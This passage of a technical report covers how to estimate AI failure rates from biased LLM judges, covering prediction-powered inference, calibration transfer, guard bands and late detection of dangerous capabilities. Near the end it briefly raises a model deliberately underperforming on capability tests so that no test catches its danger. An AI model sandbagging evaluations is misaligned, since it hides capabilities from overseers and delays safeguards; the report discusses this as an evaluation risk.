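Experts would have to read about 1,400 randomly chosen outputs to find 50 failures in a system that fails 3.5% of the time. A random sample of 250 would contain about nine. But expert labels for those 250 outputs give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate without a judge, with a standard error of only 1.2 percentage points. The corrected judge's estimate is worse, even though it uses the same number of labels and 2,000 additional verdicts.

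*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when this happens by comparing two ways of using a fixed number of human labels. One counts failures directly, and the other calibrates a judge that then grades an unlimited number of outputs. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, the paper's formula gives these results for large samples.

| Judge is right on | True failure rates at which the corrected judge is more precise than the count |
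|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

Seven recent judge models all failed to meet the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges. The table is discouraging for safety tests because their failure rates are often below 1%.

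### Prediction-powered inference

The plain count does not use the judge's 2,000 verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the trusted labels only to estimate $d$ and $f$, and does not use the number of failures in a random labelled sample. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the failure rate in the trusted sample and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust for any chance imbalance in it.

Suppose experts label 250 outputs drawn at random and find 9 failures, or 3.6%. The judge flagged 24 of the same 250 outputs, or 9.6%, but only 8.0% of the 2,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled sample happened to contain more flagged outputs than the rest, so it probably also contained slightly too many failures. The estimate should therefore move down:

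$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the failure rate in the trusted sample, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's flag rate on that sample, $\hat p$ is its flag rate on the unlabelled outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. The judge's bias affects both flag rates equally on average, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

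The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which gives $3.6 - 1.6 = 2.0\%$. This adjustment is too large for this judge. Eight of the 24 flagged outputs were failures (33%), as was 1 of the 226 others (0.4%), so an excess of 1.6 points in flags suggests an excess of only about 0.5 points in failures. A refined version called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, which here is about 0.29 and gives an estimate of 3.1%.

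The next table gives the expected standard errors for 250 randomly sampled labels and 2,000 further verdicts, assuming a true failure rate of 3.5% and the judge error rates above. These are rough approximations because only about nine of the labels would be failures.

| Estimate | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 0.6 | +4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.8 | About 0 |
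| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5 | 0 |
| Count of trusted labels | 1.2 | 0 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned $\lambda$ | 1.0 | About 0 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves part of this ordering for any imperfect judge with a positive $J$, in large samples: prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and tuning $\lambda$ reduces it further. In the paper's simulations, experts labelled 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 outputs. Tuning made the prediction-powered intervals 35% to 55% narrower. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

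The paper also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. It compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. The two judge models had a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. However, by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak added little or nothing to the human votes.

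Prediction-powered inference also works when the judge gives a rating instead of a verdict. The evaluator can use the labelled sample to estimate the average label for each rating. In a simulation with three possible ratings, all the correction methods produced intervals with roughly the right coverage, but estimating a separate value for each rating gave narrower intervals than assuming a linear relationship between ratings and labels.

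### Maximum likelihood and limits on the judge

Another approach is to ask which combination of $\theta$, $d$ and $f$ makes all the data most probable. Each labelled output falls into one of four groups:

- a failure that the judge flagged, with probability $\theta d$
- a failure that it missed, with probability $\theta(1-d)$
- a non-failure that it flagged, with probability $(1-\theta)f$
- a non-failure that it passed, with probability $(1-\theta)(1-f)$

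The judge flags each unlabelled output with probability $f + J\theta$. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observations, and the estimate is the combination of parameter values that maximises it.

In the sample of 250, the judge flagged 16 of 241 non-failures, which suggests a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. If that rate held for the 2,000 other outputs, of which the judge flagged only 8%, few of them could be real failures. The most likely combination is therefore a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a failure rate of 3.1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the 6.6% unadjusted and gives a failure rate of 1.7%.

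Yes-or-no verdicts allow a simpler calculation. The judge flagged 8.2% of all 2,250 outputs, and a third of the labelled flags were failures. It passed the other 91.8%, of which 0.4% were failures. Multiplying each share by its failure rate and adding the results gives 3.1%, the same estimate as tuned prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the two methods are equally precise in large samples.

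With few labels, either method can still go wrong by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the values that $d$ and $f$ may take. By default, these limits are 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the same labels. In the example, they allow a false-alarm rate of about 5% to 9% and a detection rate of about 68% to 94%. The unconstrained estimates already fall within these ranges, so the limits change nothing. They help when a small or unlucky sample would otherwise push the estimates to implausible values.

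Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the evaluator fixes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in advance. If the fixed values are exactly right, their formulas give a standard error of 0.6 points in the example, down from 1.0. If the evaluator fixes the false-alarm rate at 6% when it is really 5%, the estimate is about 0.8 points too low, and more data will not remove that error. Fixing the detection rate one point too high shifts the estimate by only 0.03 points.

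When data are scarce, assuming a false-alarm rate instead of estimating it can make the failure-rate estimate more accurate even if the assumed rate is slightly wrong, because the gain in precision outweighs the bias. In the example, this holds if the assumed rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of the true one. With ten times as many labels and verdicts, the margin shrinks to about 0.3 points.

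In experiments, the data-based limits improved estimates modestly. Shen and colleagues estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. With the limits, the mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best methods that had no limits, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. On a dataset of toxic comments, the limits reduced the error by up to about 9%.

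Splitting the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group's error rates separately helped more. It lowered the mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The theoretical analysis covers only fixed limits, so it does not guarantee these gains when the limits come from the same labels as the estimate.

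### How many trusted labels a judge can save

Tuned prediction-powered inference is close to the best that any method can do without introducing bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of trusted labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels. The limit applies to unbiased methods that use only the verdicts and labels, and it holds even with unlimited verdicts. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.33. The 250 labels can therefore be worth at most about 375, however many outputs the judge grades.

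Their main theorem is that the factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. This means that a judge that misgrades a larger share of outputs than the system fails on can save at most half of the labels. The theorem applies to the judge in the example, which misgrades 5.2% of outputs, while the system fails on 3.5%.

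Dorner and colleagues focus mainly on new models that may be better than any available judge. If answering a question and judging the answer are about equally hard, the judge will probably make more mistakes than the new model. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, and did so only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Larger reductions are possible when judging is much easier than the task, for example because the judge can see a reliable reference answer.

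When failures are rare, the theorem's condition is hard to avoid. A judge that is right on 99% of outputs still makes ten times as many mistakes as a system that fails on 0.1%. If that judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, it would reduce the number of trusted labels needed by only about 7%.

A judge can still be useful for finding failures. Experts who need examples to study can find them much faster by reading flagged outputs than by reading random ones. The theorem limits only how much the verdicts can improve an estimate of the failure rate.

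### When the calibration does not carry over

All these methods assume that the calibration sample reveals something about the outputs being evaluated, but they need different things to stay the same.

| Method | What must be the same in the calibration sample and the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The detection rate and the false-alarm rate |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error, which a random sample of the evaluated outputs ensures |
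| Maximum likelihood | The true failure rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate |
| Constrained maximum likelihood | The same three rates, and the limits must contain the true $d$ and $f$ |

Failures make up 20% of the calibration sample (50 of 250), and the judge flagged 22%, so its average error there is +2 points. Untuned prediction-powered inference subtracts those 2 points from the observed 8% and gives 6.0%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 3.5% because it uses $d$ and $f$ separately, so the proportion of failures in the calibration sample does not affect its estimate.

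*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms this in a simulation. The true accuracy was 50% in the test set and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased across that range. With the error rates from the paper's main simulation, untuned prediction-powered inference would be off by 10 percentage points when the calibration accuracy is 25% or 75%.

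The result requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an output is a failure. But non-failures vary, and a judge's false-alarm rate can change with the share of plain refusals, as it probably did for the MLCommons panel.

Suppose the evaluator borrows error rates $d'$ and $f'$ from another system, with separation $J'$. The Rogan–Gladen estimate then has a bias of

$$\frac{\theta\,(d-d') + (1-\theta)(f-f')}{J'}$$

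In the running example, if the true false-alarm rate is one percentage point higher than the borrowed one, the estimate is 1.1 points too high, which is almost a third of the failure rate. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would require about 8,000 labelled non-failures from each system, so a calibration check of ordinary size would miss differences large enough to matter.

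*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* studied shared calibration in simulated comparisons of two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's $J$ was 0.3 on one model, and the shared correction became more biased as the judge's $J$ on the other model rose. When the difference in $J$ reached 0.3, the corrected comparison had a larger bias and worse coverage than the uncorrected one. Tuned prediction-powered inference stayed comparatively stable because it used labels from both models.

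The same thing happened on MMLU-Pro, where shared calibration also widened the reversed gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows estimated failure rates, converted from accuracies, for Gemma 3 alone with Mistral Large as the judge. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Subject | True rate | Raw rate | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with Gemma's own error rates | Tuned prediction-powered |
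|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.2% | 22.4% | 33.2% (26–43) | 28.0% (17–41) | 25.8% (20–32) |
| Biology | 23.4% | 30.1% | 75.6% (56–100) | 42.5% (0–100) | 19.3% (11–28) |
| Law | 66.6% | 27.7% | 64.9% (35–100) | 98.1% (62–100) | 63.3% (55–71) |

In mathematics and biology, borrowing Qwen's error rates gave worse estimates than no correction. The biology estimate was 52 points too high, and the bias formula accounts for about 46 of them. Dividing by a $J$ of 0.38 magnified the difference between the judge's false-alarm rates on the two models. In law, the borrowed rates brought the estimate close to the truth, but the interval was so wide that the evaluator could not have known the estimate was close.

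Using Gemma's own labels removed the borrowing problem, but Rogan–Gladen was still not useful in biology, where the judge's $J$ on Gemma was only 0.09. The prediction-powered intervals contained the true rate in all three subjects. However, the same method estimated Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Prediction-powered inference does not allow labels to be shared between systems either. The paper shows that if the labels come from a different system, the only $\lambda$ that removes the bias is $1/J$, which turns the method into Rogan–Gladen. Its advantage comes from having labels for the system under test. Checking whether a shared calibration is justified also requires labels for that system, so sharing saves fewer labels than intended.

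Results across more systems are also mixed. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined graders that check whether a source document supports a claim. Godbole and Jia calibrated one grader on one system's outputs, applied the correction to the other five systems, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table gives the average size of the bias in the failure rate, in percentage points, on the four parts of the RAGTruth dataset.

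| Part of the dataset | No correction | Rogan–Gladen correction | Threshold tuned for zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent News | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| MARCO | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction improved the estimates on one part and made them worse on the other three. It did especially badly when the calibration labels came from the system with the fewest failures, which gave too few examples to estimate the grader's error rates well. With those labels, the average bias on CNN/DM reached 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the best system, although an evaluator may have no other labels.

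Tuning the grader's threshold worked better. This means adjusting the score at which the grader marks a claim as unsupported so that its misses and false alarms cancel in the calibration sample. Tuning reduced the bias on all four parts and avoids dividing by a small, uncertain $J$. But the errors cancel only at the calibration system's failure rate, so a threshold tuned on a system that fails 20% of the time could be badly wrong for one that fails 1% of the time.

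If evaluators know what causes the judge's errors, they can estimate $d$ and $f$ separately for each group, such as short and long replies, and combine the results, weighting each group by its share of the evaluation. Each group needs its own labeled examples, including enough non-failures to estimate its false-alarm rate.

### What verdicts alone cannot identify

Without trusted labels or outside knowledge, the judge's verdicts determine only $p$. An observed failure rate of 8% is compatible with the following cases and many others.

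| True failure rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 8% |
| 3.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 8% | 100% | 0% |
| 16% | 50% | 0% |

Each row produces the same share of flags, so grading a million more outputs would not show which row is right. Statisticians say the failure rate is not *identified*, because different true values predict exactly the same data.

To correct the bias, experts have to label at least some of the outputs that the judge passed. If they check only the flagged outputs, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they cannot tell how many failures the judge missed. In the running example, about 40% of flags are real failures, which account for 3.2 percentage points of the failure rate. The total would be 3.5% if 0.4% of the unflagged outputs were failures, and 7.8% if 5% were.

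An overall agreement rate is not enough to measure a judge's bias either. Dorner and colleagues show that an agreement rate of $r$ allows a bias of up to $1-r$ in either direction, provided the true failure rate is far enough from 0 and 1. A judge that agrees with experts on 95% of outputs could be unbiased or overstate the failure rate by 5 percentage points. Evaluators need to count separately the failures that only the judge reports and those that only the experts report.

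### Why more judges do not replace labels

Evaluators can infer the true failure rate from agreement among several judges under the strong assumption that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is given. Each judge must also be better than chance. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts on an output, and the frequencies of these patterns supply seven independent numbers. These are enough to determine the seven unknowns: the failure rate, three detection rates and three false-alarm rates.

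This calculation fails when the judges share errors. For example, if all three judges always give the same verdict and flag 8% of outputs, the method estimates that they make no errors and that the failure rate is 8%. But the verdicts would be the same if the true failure rate were 3.5% and all three judges raised the same false alarms. Modeling shared errors adds more unknowns than the verdicts can determine.

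Majority voting has a similar problem. Suppose each of three judges has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will flag only 0.7% of non-failures. Now suppose that 4% of non-failures fool all three, perhaps because they look like dangerous instructions, and that the judges make independent errors on the rest. Each judge still has a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the majority's rate is 4.0%. Adding more judges would not bring it below 4% if the same outputs fooled them too.

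Real judges share errors, as they did in *A Coin Flip for Safety* and on MMLU-Pro. So when judges agree, evaluators cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the judges are all correct or all wrong.

When trusted labels are available, adding judges is safe but may not help much. Prediction-powered inference can treat the judges' combined verdict as a single prediction of the trusted label, and its estimate remains unbiased even if every judge makes the same mistakes. Additional judges reduce the number of trusted labels needed only if they raise the correlation between the combined verdict and the trusted labels, and a judge that repeats the others' errors does not raise it.

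### Errors in the trusted labels

The corrections above treat the trusted labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that human labellers either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Godbole and Jia also assume accurate labels, but note that some of their human annotations may be wrong or ambiguous.

If the experts' labels are wrong in a consistent direction, every method corrects towards the wrong number. Suppose the true failure rate is 3.5%, and the experts catch every failure but also mislabel 1% of non-failures as failures. The failure rate in their labels is then about 4.5%. With enough labels from randomly sampled cases, the plain count, Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference all converge to that figure.

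The experts' mistakes also make the judge look worse than it is. More than a fifth of the outputs they label as failures are actually fine, and the judge correctly passes most of those. Its measured detection rate is therefore 72%, when the true rate is 90%. If the judge shares the experts' mistakes, it looks better than it is.

This mistake matters less when the calibration sample contains many failures. In the sample with 50 failures and 200 non-failures, the experts would mislabel about 2 non-failures as failures, so almost all the cases they labelled as failures would still be real failures. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would then be 3.7% instead of 4.5%.

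A 1% error rate is optimistic for difficult tasks. In the Android study, pairs of annotators disagreed on 11.6% of attempts before discussing them. A more careful panel could recheck a random subset of the labels, including some that the first experts marked as non-failures, to estimate how often the first experts err in each direction. Evaluators could then correct the labels the same way they correct the judge, though this would add another source of uncertainty.

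## What does bias do to a pass-or-fail decision?

Evaluators often measure a failure rate to make a decision, such as whether to release a system or whether it meets a standard. They compare the rate with a limit, and the decision can be wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* passes a system whose true failure rate is above the limit, and a *false rejection* fails a system whose true rate is within it. The JCGM, which is also responsible for the metrologists' Guide, covers both errors in its 2012 guidance on deciding whether an item meets a requirement. It calls their probabilities the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, because the customer usually bears the loss when a faulty item is accepted and the producer bears it when a good item is rejected.

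Random error can make an evaluator pass a system that should fail or fail one that should pass. Both mistakes happen mainly with systems close to the failure-rate limit, and both become rarer as the evaluator tests more outputs. Bias instead changes which limit the evaluator is enforcing.

### The limit that a biased grader enforces

Suppose a standard allows a true failure rate of at most $t$. By the equation for the observed rate, a system exactly at that limit has an observed rate of

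$$t' = f + (d-f)\,t$$

An evaluator who compares the observed rate with this *shifted limit* makes the right decision, apart from random error. An evaluator who compares it with $t$ itself enforces a different limit on the true rate:

$$t_{\text{enforced}} = \frac{t-f}{d-f}$$

The table applies this to some of the graders from earlier sections.

| Grader | $d$ | $f$ | Enforced limit if the stated limit is 1% | If 5% | If 20% |
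|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses failures, no false alarms | 60% | 0% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 33% |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 1.8% | No system passes | 5.5% | 31% |
| Chatbot judge (invented) | 90% | 1.2% | No system passes | 4.3% | 21% |
| Simulated judge | 70% | 10% | No system passes | No system passes | 17% |

"No system passes" means that false alarms alone put the observed failure rate above the limit, even for a system that never fails. A system could still pass by chance on a particular sample. In general, the enforced limit is stricter than the stated limit when the stated limit is below the grader's crossing point, and looser when it is above.

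The direction of the grader's errors determines which verdicts an evaluator can rely on. If a grader raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is at least as high as the observed rate, so an observed rate above the limit is strong evidence against the system, but a pass may be wrong. If a grader misses no failures, a pass is reliable, but a failed test may be wrong.

### More outputs, more false acceptances

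Take the grader in the first row and a standard that allows a failure rate of 1%. A system with a true rate of 1.5% should fail, but the grader detects only 60% of its failures, so its observed rate is 0.9%. The evaluator passes any system with an observed rate of up to 1%. These are the chances that the system passes:

| Outputs tested | Perfect grader | Grader that detects 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|
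| 1,000 | 12% | 71% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.001% | 87% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 99.95% |

Grading more outputs makes a false acceptance extremely unlikely with a perfect grader but almost certain with the biased one, because the biased grader's observed rate settles at 0.9%, just under the limit. At 1,000 outputs, the biased grader still leads to a correct rejection 29% of the time, but only because random error pushes the observed rate over the limit. An evaluator who saw a close result and asked for ten times as much data would be more confident in the wrong decision.

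### A test built on the shifted limit

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the shifted limit into a statistical test. The test assumes that the system's failure rate is at or above the limit, and passes the system only if there is strong evidence against that assumption. It has four steps.

1. Experts label a small random sample of outputs. The judge grades the same outputs, which gives the estimates $\hat d$ and $\hat f$.
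2. The evaluator calculates the shifted limit, $\hat t' = \hat f + (\hat d - \hat f)\,t$.
3. The judge alone grades a much larger set of $n$ outputs and flags a share $\hat p$ of them.
4. The evaluator passes the system if $\hat p$ is below

$$c = \hat t' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat t'(1-\hat t')}{n} + t^2\,\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{m_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of failures and non-failures that the experts labelled. The factor 1.645 is meant to give a 5% chance of falsely accepting a system exactly at the limit. The first term under the root comes from random error in the large set. The other two come from not knowing $d$ and $f$ exactly, so a smaller calibration sample makes the test stricter.

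In the example, suppose the judge flagged 60 of 100 known failures and none of the known non-failures. The shifted limit is then 0.6%, and a system passes only if the judge flags less than 0.45% of its 10,000 outputs. A system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would pass less than once in a million evaluations.

The theorem is weaker than the abstract's claim that false acceptances are controlled at any finite sample size. It limits the chance of false acceptance to 5% plus a remainder of unspecified size that shrinks as the samples grow. This limit also holds only on average over calibration samples, so it does not protect an evaluator who draws a misleading one.

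This is a practical problem because failures are rare in many safety tests. If the judge flags all five failures in a calibration sample, the formula treats the detection rate as 100% with no uncertainty. A judge that detects only 60% of failures would flag all five 8% of the time. If it also raised no false alarms, the evaluator would use an acceptance limit of 0.84%, and the system that fails 1.5% of the time would pass about a quarter of evaluations with 10,000 outputs. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations lose precision for rare failures and very small calibration samples, and suggest using exact binomial intervals instead.

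They also describe a false acceptance. A small language model classified tweets as hate speech or not, and its error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. On the 25 tweets that had expert labels, the judge flagged all 8 of the model's mistakes but also 9 of its 17 correct answers. This gave a false-alarm rate of 53%, which shifted the limit on the share of answers flagged to 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of answers on the large set, so the model passed.

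An evaluator could have noticed that something was wrong, because the observed rate was below the estimated false-alarm rate $\hat f$, and only random error can push it below the true one. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have given a failure rate of −17%. Three other calibration samples for the same model and judge gave estimated false-alarm rates between 0% and 16%. Whether the observed rate lies between $\hat f$ and $\hat d$ is therefore worth checking before trusting a pass. An $\hat f$ that is too high makes the shifted limit too high and lets bad systems through, whereas one that is too low only makes the test stricter.

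In experiments with larger samples, the test mostly worked as intended. The simulations used 100 expert labels, 10,000 judge verdicts and a limit of 25%, and repeated each evaluation 1,000 times. With a detection rate of 95%, false acceptances stayed below 5% even when the judge flagged most of the non-failures. False rejections became more common as the false-alarm rate rose, and at 50% the test was no better than using the 100 expert labels alone. Experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B gave similar results.

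Prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the acceptable systems than this test did, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept this lower pass rate because their test shows how good the judge is. No practical method matched a hypothetical test given the exact values of $d$ and $f$, and they call the difference the "Oracle Gap".

They also work out when the judge is worth using at all. In large samples, their test produces fewer false rejections than the expert labels alone if

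$$J^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{t^2\,d(1-d)}{\theta} + \frac{(1-t)^2 f(1-f)}{1-\theta}\right]$$

This is hard to achieve when failures are rare. If a system's true failure rate is 0.5%, the limit is 1% and the judge detects 90% of failures, the judge's false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.2%. Few of the judges in this report come close to that on hard-to-grade outputs.

### Guard bands

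Metrologists have a simpler way to avoid false acceptances. They accept an item only if its measured value is better than the limit by some margin. The JCGM calls the limit on the true value the *tolerance limit*, the limit on the measured value the *acceptance limit*, and the interval between them the *guard band*. Without a guard band, an item measured almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of violating it. A common guard band is two standard uncertainties wide, which lowers that chance to at most 2.3% for any accepted item if the errors are normally distributed.

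A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, for people who need to be sure the limit was exceeded before they act against someone. If a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, officers have to measure about 107 km/h before they can be 99.9% sure the driver was speeding.

Reducing the risk of accepting a bad item increases the risk of rejecting a good one, and vice versa. In one of the JCGM's examples, a machine makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of tolerance. An inspection with a narrow guard band rejects 9 of the 10 bad resistors, but it also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones. The proportion of bad resistors in what the customer receives falls from 10% to about 1%, but almost half of the rejected resistors were good.

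The right width for the band depends on how much loss each kind of mistake causes, and the guidance leaves that choice to businesses and policymakers. For example, if a false acceptance causes 19 times as much loss as a false rejection, an evaluator who wants to minimise the expected loss should accept a system only when the chance that it violates the limit is below 5%.

All of this assumes that the metrologist has already corrected for every significant systematic effect that they recognise. An evaluator who skips this step and bases the band on sampling error alone gets little protection. With a limit of 1% and 10,000 outputs, a band for a 5% risk gives an acceptance limit of

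$$1\% - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.84\%$$

The system with a true rate of 1.5% and an observed rate of 0.9% now passes 25% of the time, which is better than 87% but far from the intended 5%. With more data, it wrongly passes more often, because the band shrinks. At 100,000 outputs, the acceptance limit is 0.95%, and the system passes 95% of the time.

A band has to include the bias to protect against it. Suppose the evaluator knows the grader raises no false alarms but thinks its detection rate could be as low as 50%. In the worst case, the shifted limit is 0.5%, and subtracting the allowance for sampling error leaves an acceptance limit of about 0.38%. The next table compares this rule with the others for 10,000 outputs and two systems, one that should fail and one that should pass.

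| Band allows for | Acceptance limit | Chance of passing: true rate 1.5%, $d$ = 60% | Chance of passing: true rate 0.6%, $d$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Sampling error | 0.84% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Sampling error and $d$ as low as 75% | 0.61% | 0.05% | 96% |
| Sampling error and $d$ as low as 50% | 0.38% | Practically 0 | 8% |

The last row shows that caution can fail a system that meets the limit. The system's failure rate of 0.6% is well within the limit, and the grader is fairly good, detecting 80% of failures. But the evaluator does not know the grader is this good, so the system passes only 8% of the time. Grading ten times as many outputs would raise that to only about 22%.

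Better knowledge of the grader helps much more. A detection rate that could be as low as 50% is what an evaluator is left with after seeing the grader catch 8 of 10 known failures, since the lower 95% limit is then 49%. If it caught 160 of 200, the lower limit would be about 75%, and the same system would pass 96% of the time. (The limit on $d$ and the allowance for sampling error each carry a 5% risk, so the combined risk can approach 10%.)

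Experts would have to read about 33,000 random outputs from this system to find 200 failures. If they simply counted failures, reading about 4,300 outputs would give them a 90% chance of correctly passing the system. In practice, the known failures have to come from a source that requires less reading, such as deliberately inserted errors or a worse system. The evaluator then has to assume that the grader catches this system's real failures as often as it catches those.

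### Late warnings about dangerous capabilities

Developers also set limits on capabilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. A high score is the worrying result in these tests, so false acceptance happens when a test understates what the model can do. Grading errors or weak elicitation can cause this. Because capabilities grow from one model to the next, a later model will eventually score above the limit despite the bias, so the error delays the safeguards.

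Suppose a capability doubles every $D$ months and the tests understate it by a factor of $k$. The measured value reaches the threshold only when the true value is $k$ times the threshold, which takes another $\log_2 k$ doublings:

$$\text{delay} = D\,\log_2 k$$

If a model's capability doubles every 4 months and the tests understate it by a factor of $k = 2$, the developer notices 4 months late that the model has crossed the threshold. The delay is 2.3 months for $k = 1.5$ and 8 months for $k = 4$. Faster growth shortens the delay but does not make the error less serious, because the model is still $k$ times as capable as the threshold allows when the developer notices.

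A guard band works here too. If developers think their tests may understate a capability by a factor of 2, they can act when the measured value reaches half the threshold. If they also test only every 4 months, and the capability doubles in that time, they need to act at a quarter of the threshold. Otherwise a model could pass one test and cross the threshold before the next.

The formula treats the understatement as a fixed factor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model detection as a matter of chance instead. They put all dangers on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples, and estimate a system's danger by the highest level that any test detects. The tests have a *sensitivity* $r$ at each level. If $r$ is constant, the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing of a threshold $y^*$ by the time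 the system has reached level $y$ is

$$e^{-r(y-y^*)}$$

As the system becomes more dangerous, the estimate settles at an average of $1/r$ levels below the truth. It is never too high, because tests in the model never raise false alarms.

The examples compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, with a threshold at level 5. (Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results.) In the second half of the table, the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had the resources to build tests for more dangerous systems.

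| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | Close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Less sensitive | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| More sensitive, few tests above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Less sensitive, few tests above level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 |

The average lag is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which the tests never detect the crossing. If the threshold lies in the range that has few tests, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. When the strong tests cover only the most dangerous levels, above level 6, they usually detect the crossing eventually, but about one level later, and the danger estimate is far too low when the system reaches the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between severe dangers and dangers close to the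 current estimate.

The numbers are illustrative. If each level were one doubling and a doubling took 4 months, a lag of 1.5 levels would be 6 months. The model probably understates the effect of systematic errors, because it gives the tests a new chance to detect the danger each time the system improves. If a single cause made all the tests miss the danger, such as the system deliberately doing badly on them, further improvements would not provide that chance. Bova and colleagues treat this problem as the tests becoming less sensitive at higher levels of danger. They also note that detecting the danger quickly does not help if the developer dismisses the result as a false alarm, which is more tempting when a deadline is close.

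### Margins in rules and company decisions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, developers define the level of risk they will accept and apply the margin when they decide whether a model meets it. The margin has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, safeguards that people get around, and weaknesses in the assessment itself. The Code's examples of such weaknesses are poor elicitation and the track record of similar assessments. This margin is a guard band that explicitly covers measurement bias, but the Code doesn't specify a width, so developers have to choose one that is "appropriate" to the risk.

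OpenAI has handled the problem with precautionary classifications. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, including High and Critical, which call for stronger safeguards. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified Astra as Critical.

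These decisions place the burden of proof on the claim that the system is below the limit, as Feng and colleagues do. This protects against understatement when the developer already suspects that the model is close to the limit, but not when weak tests make the model appear far below it.

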